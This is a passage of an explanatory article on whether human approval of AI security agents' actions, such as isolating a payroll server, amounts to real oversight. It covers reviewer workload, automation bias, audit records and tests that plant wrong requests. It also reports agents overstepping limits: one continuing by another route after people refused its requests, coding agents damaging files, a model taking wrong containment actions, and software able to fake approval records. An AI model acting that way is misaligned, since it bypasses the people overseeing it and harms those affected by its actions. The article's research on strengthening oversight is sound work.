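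Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents. The survey can't establish causes, but it casts doubt on the AI Act's approach of making overseers aware of automation bias, since the developers who knew of problems were not more likely to check closely.

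Reviewers also seem to become less strict with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Some of this may be deserved trust, since the agents' code may have improved.

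Fatigue is another explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. Similarly, if an analyst refused to isolate a payroll server, a containment agent could then propose disabling the server's service account.

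The content of the request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. The request "Isolate SRV-0412" has the same defect if it omits that SRV-0412 runs payroll.

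### 86 seconds for each request

Even a conscientious analyst needs time. Suppose three analysts work an eight-hour shift and can spend 40% of it on approvals. Together they have

3 × 480 × 0.4 = 576 minutes.

If their agents send 400 requests during the shift, each request gets about 86 seconds. In that time an analyst has to open the alert, find out what the machine does, look at the evidence and decide.

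The analysts at the university took much longer over a whole ticket, even with the assistant's help. The three who used it most had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. These times include interruptions and writing the report, so deciding whether to approve an action should take less time. But if a proper check took five minutes, three analysts could handle only 115 requests in a shift, and 400 requests would need 11 analysts.

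In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items to review, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewers' total time. When *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, some items go unreviewed or all of them get a less thorough review. Naito cites research on US patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

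Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. In Naito's model, doubling their number delays the overload by only 2.6 years if the total load grows by 30% a year. The model is theoretical and concerns fields in which anyone can submit work, such as patent applications. A SOC resembles these fields in that attackers can create as many alerts as they like.

Requests may also arrive unevenly, so an analyst could have much less than the average of 86 seconds for some of them. An attack that reaches 30 machines in five minutes could produce 30 requests in that time, which would give a lone night analyst ten seconds for each.

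Isolations alone shouldn't overload analysts on ordinary days. A company that isolates 200 machines a year averages about four a week, which leaves plenty of time to study each one. The queue reaches 400 when the agent also needs approval to block an address, reset a password or close an alert. The analyst then probably gives a rare important request the same few seconds as the hundreds of unimportant ones.

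### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 14 of the wrong requests and mistakenly rejects 10 right ones. A careless reviewer also rejects 24 requests, but at random, perhaps to look attentive. On average, the careless reviewer catches 24 × 20/1,000 = 0.48 wrong requests.

| | Careful | Careless, on average |
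|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 976 (97.6%) | 976 (97.6%) |
| Wrong requests rejected | 14 | 0.48 |
| Right requests rejected | 10 | 23.52 |
| Wrong requests approved | 6 | 19.52 |

The careless reviewer has about a 61% chance of catching none of the wrong requests. Yet a manager who looks only at the approval rate can't tell this reviewer from a careful one, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. An auditor who samples only approved actions has the same problem. The experiment with paid testers could measure care because the researchers knew which request was wrong.

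A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether analysts review actions carefully. A low rate doesn't prove careful review either, because an analyst who fears blame for outages might reject any action that affects a server.

The table also shows that careful review has a drawback besides delay. If the requests are to isolate machines, the reviewer prevents 14 needless outages but mistakenly leaves 10 real attackers connected. If leaving an attacker connected does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a needless outage, the company would have been better off without the review, even before counting the delay to the other 976 requests. Leaving the attacker connected very likely does that much harm when fast-moving ransomware is on an ordinary laptop, but it might not when the machine to be isolated is a hospital's patient records system.

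The agent's error rate matters even more. Suppose the payroll company's analyst is as accurate as the careful reviewer, catching 70% of wrong isolations and refusing about 1% of correct ones. At the 99% precision Microsoft claims, two of the company's 200 isolations a year are wrong. The analyst would prevent 1.4 of those on average but also refuse about two correct ones, which is a poor trade-off.

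Other tools may be much less precise. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated a language model that isolated machines and accounts by itself whenever its confidence was at least 0.8. The model took 16 actions a day, two of which were wrong. At that rate, 25 of the company's 200 isolations would be wrong. The same analyst would prevent 17 or 18 of those and refuse only about two correct ones. An analyst who caught 13.6%, as the paid testers did, would prevent three or four.

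In the simulation, automatic containment was faster than having a person review every alert, but it stopped fewer attacks, partly because the model classified some real ones as harmless. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated SOC contained 32 of 73 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. With automatic containment, it contained 17 in a median of 8.9 minutes, with six reviews a day. The researchers drew the human's delay from an assumed distribution, so the result is not evidence of how carefully real analysts work.

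### Green's review and what has followed

The problem is older than AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the US scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, for example in courts and welfare offices. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing them. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it.

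Later experiments support the first point for newer systems. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a hidden defect that passed the available checks, and sometimes visibly failed a check. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, typically because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault.

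A wrong isolation request resembles a hidden defect when it reaches the analyst, because the alert is plausible and nothing has broken yet. The failure becomes visible once the payroll server is offline and staff start calling. People may therefore be better at spotting a needless isolation after it happens than before, though Dissanayake and colleagues did not test security work.

A better interface doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with a redesigned interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

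Similar evidence comes from medicine. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias, or following the AI's bad advice, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. That is a share of their errors, not of all the scans they read.

Green's conclusion needs some qualification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable. The university analysts, who signed their reports and knew their network, rejected many of the assistant's proposals. People can sometimes review proposals effectively, so a company has to find out whether its own analysts can do so under its own conditions.

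### How many companies let AI act alone?

Darktrace, which sells software that contains attacks autonomously, found in a survey of security professionals that 14% let AI act without a person's approval. The company has a commercial interest in the result, since a low figure would help it present customers as falling behind attackers. Its account of how soon its own customers switch to full autonomy suggests a faster shift than the survey does.

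The other 86% don't necessarily review anything. Some may not use AI for response at all. Others may believe that a person approves every action when the software's settings let some actions run without approval, as can happen with Microsoft's "semi" automation levels. And where a company does require approval, the analyst may give it without reading anything.

Requiring approval for a coding agent's actions does not ensure that developers review them closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, so at least 27% did both. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

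People also turn approval off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. A SOC controls its settings more tightly than a lone developer does, but an analyst with 400 requests in the queue has the same motive to turn approval off.

### When people do catch errors

The strongest argument for approval is that agents still make mistakes a person could stop. *OpenSec* (2026) tested language models as incident responders on evidence that included misleading material planted by an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of 40 test episodes. It identified the real threat each time but also acted against harmless targets. It had fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its containment actions. Newer models may well do better, but GPT-5.2 acted too readily, and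 a person who asks "why this server?" could prevent some of those mistakes.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work. It cites analysts' knowledge of context and their ability to recognise threats that are new to a model.

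People also do better than the paid testers when they understand what they are approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

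Participants needed only 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, the recipient or the amount of money involved. Participants also distinguished between cases, with 88% allowing a call to the airport to confirm a flight and 21% allowing a public post announcing that the user was travelling. An analyst would need longer to judge an isolation, because they may need to check logs. Still, the result suggests that 86 seconds is too short mainly when the analyst has to find the relevant facts.

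The university SOC provides similar evidence from real security work. Analysts distrusted the assistant's written summaries of what other tools had found, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots from those tools. Analysts used the assistant on three tickets in the four weeks before the change and on 105 afterwards. The screenshots let analysts check a claim without redoing the work, but may also have made the drafts easier to accept.

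Developers who inspect the exact changes an agent has made to their code are also less likely to give unchecked approval to four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check. For a containment request, the equivalent might be a list of the services that would stop.

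The evidence that people review requests better when they get fewer of them is mixed. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans their agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are rarer and cover more work, so users have more reason to read them, but they may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous. The paid testers did worse as they saw more requests, yet even early in a session they missed more than four out of five dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, one group saw only 10 of the 18 requests because a model had filtered out eight harmless ones. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw all 18.

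High stakes don't guarantee close review either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. However, some of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked important work more closely.

Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said that analysts with limited knowledge of the field tend to trust automated suggestions more than senior analysts do. Although this is an impression and not a measurement, it is a reason to send the request to isolate the payroll server to an experienced analyst instead of whoever is next on the call-out list.

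Pre-authorisation still requires judgement. A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had set no rules. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than that group (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). Yan added some participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than it looks. Similarly, a head of IT who writes "ask the analyst" next to every server has decided very little in advance.

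## What would a record need to contain to show that a review took place?

A good record lets an outsider check whether a decision made sense, though no record can prove that the approver thought about it. It needs to include the evidence, the time spent, the options, the reason, the approver's authority and the later outcome. To learn whether approvers catch mistakes, a company has to test them with requests it knows to be wrong. Some official guidance already recommends this, but the European standard on human oversight is still a draft.

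### Two records of one isolation

Suppose the payroll company requires prior approval, and at 02:19 the duty analyst, M. Keller, approves isolating the payroll server. The company could store either of these records.

| | Short record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Person and time | M. Keller, 02:19 | M. Keller, 02:19 |
| Decision | "Approved" | Isolation approved |
| Evidence shown | Nothing | EDR alert, list of rewritten files, deleted backups, login from an unfamiliar machine |
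| Time spent | Nothing | Request opened at 02:14, raw alert at 02:15, decision at 02:19 |
| Alternatives offered | Nothing | Disable the account only, block traffic to other servers, do nothing |
| Reason | Nothing | "No encryption job in the change calendar. The on-call administrator started none. Next payroll run is Thursday." |
| Authority | Nothing | On-call role that may approve or refuse any server isolation |
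| Later outcome | Nothing | Ransomware confirmed at 07:50, server rebuilt and reconnected on Wednesday |

An outsider can conclude from the short record that somebody using Keller's account accepted the request at 02:19. Keller may not have known that the server runs payroll.

The fuller record lets the outsider judge whether the evidence supported isolation and whether five minutes was enough to check it. The outsider can also look up the change calendar and ask the administrator about the call. The authority field matters because some reviewers can't change anything. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a prison officer who handles an algorithm's prediction of reoffending but may not alter it or the decision based on it.

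A good outcome is weaker evidence of a review than it looks, because an analyst who approves everything unread will also be right whenever the agent is right. The company should lock the recorded reason for the decision before the outcome is known, so that Keller cannot improve it afterwards.

Many proposed records contain much more detail about the machine than about the person. *Agentic AI in Regulated Infrastructure*, a practitioner's article, recommends storing what triggered an agent's action, what it observed, which alternatives it considered, what it changed and whether the change worked. Its minimal record includes only an identity and a timestamp for the human approval. A company could follow that design closely and still have only Keller's signature as evidence of a review.

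Keller or the software could also fake every field in the fuller record. A request can stay open for five minutes while the analyst does something else. The agent can list the evidence and alternatives, draft the reason, and store all of it when Keller clicks once. Auditors could once look for identical wording, but a language model can write a different plausible reason each time. The article's signed, append-only storage prevents people from changing entries later, but not from storing false ones.

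The hardest entries to fake are those an auditor can check against another source, such as a call that appears in the phone log or a fact that wasn't in the agent's summary. Auditors with limited time should start with these entries.

### Planting wrong requests

Other industries test reviewers with cases whose answers are known. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and US clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside those of real patients without being told the correct results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies developing AI run similar tests by planting flawed proposals from AI agents and measuring the share that staff override. The report found no published test of this kind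 on the people who work behind those companies' automated monitors.

In a SOC, Keller might receive a planted request to isolate a healthy server that appears to have ransomware. The change calendar shows a scheduled encryption job, so Keller should refuse. If Keller approves, the test software intercepts the command and the server stays online.

Suppose the payroll company plants 30 such requests in a year and its analysts refuse 24. The catch rate is 24/30 = 80%, but 30 cases are a small sample. The usual exact method looks for the true catch rates, *p*, at which a result this high or this low would be unlikely, with *X* as the number caught:

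P(*X* ≥ 24) = 2.5% when *p* ≈ 0.61, and P(*X* ≤ 24) = 2.5% when *p* ≈ 0.92.

The 95% interval for the analysts' catch rate is roughly 61% to 92%. The company can be confident that they catch more than half of such requests, but they may miss anywhere from one in twelve to two in five. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either way would take some 250 planted requests, more than the 200 real isolations the company has in a year.

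The total can also hide a difference between shifts. If the analysts caught all 20 requests planted by day but only four of the ten planted at night, the intervals would be 83% to 100% for the day and 12% to 74% for the night. The company would then have good reason to change its night shift, but much less reason to judge individual analysts, because one who catches five out of five could still have a true catch rate as low as 48%.

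A catch rate means little without the rate of wrongly refused requests, since an analyst who refuses everything catches all 30. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors, and the best system found 71. The test did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to everything might have scored well too.

The planted requests also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, people checked pairs of faces that software had wrongly matched. At the software's strictest setting, they detected less than half as many wrong matches as at looser settings, presumably because the remaining pairs looked more alike. A good containment agent leaves only the difficult mistakes for Keller, so a test built from obvious ones would overstate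 how well the analysts catch mistakes. Some requests should be wrong because of what they leave out, since all seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions.

Finally, the company should count how often analysts refuse a containment action, not how often they doubt one, because an analyst who finds an alert odd but approves the action anyway hasn't prevented an outage. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that were deliberately wrong. The experts agreed less with the wrong ratings, but changed their own rating in only 21% of those cases, compared with 17% when the AI was right.

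### The risks of testing in live operations

At five minutes each, 30 planted requests take only two and a half hours of analysts' time a year, although somebody also has to design them. The greater risk is that one arrives during a real attack and delays a real isolation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular "red team" anomalies, but only when they don't impair operators' performance or affect individuals.

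The software that intercepts approvals is also a risk. If it mistakes a real request for a planted one, the machine will stay connected even after Keller approves its isolation. An intruder who learned how the company labels its tests could disguise an attack as a test. The payroll company should keep the labels secret, send the real machine's alerts through a separate route, and stop all tests as soon as an incident begins.

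People outside the SOC may also react to a planted request. Keller might wake an administrator, or an MDR firm might warn its customer and start preparing an incident report. Somebody who knows about the test has to be on call to end it quickly. Analysts who have seen several planted requests might also dismiss a real attack as another test.

Planting wrong requests to test analysts changes their work by making errors more common. At 99% precision, two of the company's 200 real requests are wrong. With 30 planted requests, 32 of 230 are wrong, or about one in seven, so analysts have more reason to look closely. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, which probably makes the results too favourable. A company that publishes an 80% catch rate should say how often it plants requests.

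Replaying old cases in a training system avoids most of these dangers, but analysts then know that nothing is at stake. Replay is probably still the better choice for a company with one night analyst.

### Second reviews, refusals and reversals

A second analyst can also provide evidence by re-examining a sample of real approvals, preferably without seeing the first verdict. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that two independent assessments keep the first judgement from biasing the second. For tasks that are not urgent, it also suggests recording an operator's own judgement before revealing the system's. Keller has no time to do this at 02:14, but the second analyst can do it when reviewing the approval in the morning.

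A random sample will often contain no mistakes, as with the auditor's 25 approvals. The EDPS checklist gives a 10% sample as an example, which would cover only 20 of the payroll company's 200 isolations. The EDPS also recommends more scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The company could review every server isolation and a few of the laptop isolations.

The sample should also include refusals. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive deliberately misleading information. In a SOC, such a test might have the agent answer Keller's refusal by falsely claiming that the encryption job had been cancelled. An analyst who had a good reason to refuse would check the calendar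 again before giving in.

These logs can measure the quality of decisions if they also record what happened afterwards. Keller's refusal to isolate a machine was a mistake if an intruder later used it, and an approval was a mistake if staff released the server because they found no attack. Releasing a server after a clean-up doesn't mean the approval was wrong, so the log has to record why each isolation ended.

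The EDPS checklist includes the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as possible performance measures. The detection rate is the better target, because a manager who rewards overrides will get more of them whether or not the agent was wrong.

For after-the-fact review, the company should record when each step happened. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the action to the alarm, from the alarm to the review, and from the review to the remedy. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the log had recorded only when the review began, the response would have looked almost immediate.

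### Does a fuller record leave less time for the review?

An analyst who has 86 seconds for each request and spends 30 of them filling in fields loses about a third of the time for checking, which could matter a good deal. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked financial drafts, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of a company's accounts, and all of them with nine lookups. People tire and models don't, but Keller also has to look things up, such as opening the calendar to find a scheduled encryption job.

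Software can store the evidence, options, times and role automatically, but these fields show the least about what Keller did. The company could also ask Keller for one short sentence, in Keller's own words, naming a fact that Keller checked. Writing "no job in the calendar", for example, takes a few seconds and gives an auditor something to verify. A drop-down menu of reasons would be faster, but analysts would soon learn to pick the top one.

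The company can test whether the sentence improves or weakens reviews by planting requests with and without it. The test would need many cases. If analysts caught 24 of 30 without the sentence and 20 of 30 with it, the difference could easily be due to chance. An MDR firm that handles requests for hundreds of customers could get a clear answer much sooner than the payroll company.

The other remedy is to ask for fewer approvals.

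### Reserving approval for actions that are hard to undo

*Agentic AI in Regulated Infrastructure* sorts an agent's actions into four levels by their consequences. At the first and most independent level, the agent performs routine repairs and tells staff afterwards. At the second, it follows pre-approved procedures while a person watches. At the third, it needs approval before changing network policy or access. At the fourth, which covers new or spreading failures, it only advises.

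Under this scheme, isolating a machine or disabling an account would usually need approval, because both change access or network settings. Requiring approval makes sense for ordinary administration, where waiting an hour is harmless, but during an attack the delay may do more damage than a mistaken action would.

Sorting by reversibility accounts for this better. It should depend on whether staff can undo the harm as well as the setting. The payroll company might use the following rules.

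| Action | Can staff undo the harm? | Arrangement | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Usually, within minutes of noticing | Pre-authorised, with review by the next working day | The rule applied, when the isolation ended and why |
| Isolate the payroll server on an ordinary night | Yes, if somebody looks within a few hours | Pre-authorised, with an immediate call to the analyst | The same, plus the time until review |
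| Isolate the payroll server the night before payday | Only partly, since salaries may be late | The analyst has ten minutes to refuse, then the isolation runs | The fuller record, or a note that nobody answered |
| Wipe a disk | No, unless there is a good backup | Prior approval in every case | The fuller record |

Analysts then have fewer requests to answer, and each deserves their attention. But the pre-authorised rows need a limit, because wrongly isolating a hundred laptops at once is not a small, reversible mistake. The article recommends a "circuit breaker" that halts an agent when its error rate or its effect on services passes a set threshold. A low limit, though, would stop the agent during an attack on many machines at once, when the company needs it most.

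Rare approvals are also harder to test. If analysts approve only a dozen actions a year, 30 planted requests would outnumber the real ones. The EDPS also warns that people lose vigilance when a system seldom fails visibly. Exercises provide better evidence for disk wipes. For pre-authorised actions, the company can measure wrong isolations and how long they last, without inferring anything from a signature.

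If the agent needs frequent correction even within these rules, adding approvers will not solve the problem. The EDPS checklist says an organisation should not put such a system into production until it has fixed the underlying problems.

### What official texts ask for

Under Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, organisations should define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve, according to the government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. They should also be "auditing the effectiveness of human approvals" and backing up those approvals with automated monitoring, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia reports the same advice. An audit of effectiveness would need more than a full set of sign-off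 records.

The EDPS distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which a person actively improves decisions, from "effective" oversight, which tangibly affects outcomes. Its checklist covers workload limits per shift, operators' reaction times and tests of how they decide without the system's help. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, but the EDPS did not design it as a formal compliance test. The checklist doesn't bind the payroll company, though the company could adopt most of it.

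Under the UK's draft guidance on automated decisions about people, a reviewer must be able to change a decision before it affects the person, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. Reviewing an account lock the next morning would be too late, as it would be under the EU's GDPR. The paper *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that both EU laws neglect the quality of oversight, and calls for continuous assessment of whether human control works.

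European standards may eventually add detail, but work on logging is ahead of work on oversight. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 once covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS, 2025). The European standards bodies sent out a later version for comment in May 2026, and it covers only logging (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Oversight and transparency have moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, which ISS (2026) registered as a new project in March. That draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it may give little guidance on how a SOC should test its analysts.

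The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 also covers logging and could help companies keep logs that auditors can use. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gave June 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

To save time, the European bodies have agreed to skip the final vote on a draft that gets a positive response at the comment stage. They would then address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). None of these three standards appears to have been published by early December 2026.

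### A contract penalty as a sign of real oversight

A customer can't tell from a correct isolation whether a competent analyst was backing up the system. Bauer models a contract clause that might help customers tell, in which a firm promises to pay a large sum if its service fails. In the model, only a firm with real human backup could afford to promise a large enough sum. The model covers penalties agreed between companies, not regulators' fines.

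Let *v* be the value of the contract and *θ* the chance that the customer can prove a failure. To compensate the customer on average, the promised payment must be at least *v*/*θ*. It must also be within the firm's means and no more than *m* × *v*, where *m* is the multiple of the loss that courts will enforce. Bauer sets

*θ* = *θ*₀ × (1 − *s*),

where *θ*₀ is the basic chance of proving an error and *s* measures how far the reviewer and the agent share the same AI model's mistakes. Take a contract worth €100,000, with *θ*₀ = 0.85 and *s* = 0.3. Then *θ* is 0.595, and the firm must promise about €168,000. If better logs raised *θ*₀ to 0.95, €150,000 would be enough. If *s* rose to 0.5 instead, because the analyst checked the agent's work with a similar model, the figure would be €235,000.

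Courts may not enforce that much. Since the *Cavendish* judgment of 2015, English courts strike down a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that maintaining human backup could be such an interest, but that a court would recognise it only where the penalty the market expects is large enough to set firms with real backup apart. What courts enforce then depends on what people expect them to enforce:

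next *m* = 1 + *λF*(*m*).

*F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a multiple of *m* is large enough, and *λ* is the extra multiple that courts allow when they recognise the interest. For England, Bauer sets *λ* at 3. If the market expects *m* = 2, the formula gives 2.38, and repeating it raises the multiple to 4. If the market expects 1.5, the formula gives 1.03 and then 1, which is ordinary compensation. The dividing line between these two outcomes is 1.77. In the US and Austria, by Bauer's figures, the multiple always ends at 1.

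Insurance adds to what a firm can pay. If insurers withdraw AI cover and the firm can pay only 1.5 times the contract's value, the expected multiple falls below the dividing line within three periods. It then drops to 1 and stays there even after the cover returns. A one-period withdrawal does no lasting harm. Bauer also tests a version with random shocks, in which recovery is possible but usually takes a very long time.

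The model depends on courts recognizing human backup as a legitimate interest, which no court is known to have done. Bauer chose the numbers from a few legal sources and assumed error rates instead of estimating them. Other plausible choices put England's dividing line anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.2. A computer has checked part of the proof, but that can't show whether judges behave as the model assumes. Companies could also avoid the limit by writing the payment as a price adjustment, which the *Cavendish* test doesn't cover. Bauer discloses running a compliance consultancy.

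Even an enforceable penalty would give an MDR firm an incentive to get good results rather than to review requests. A firm with a very precise detector might never have to pay, even if its night analyst approved every request without reading it.
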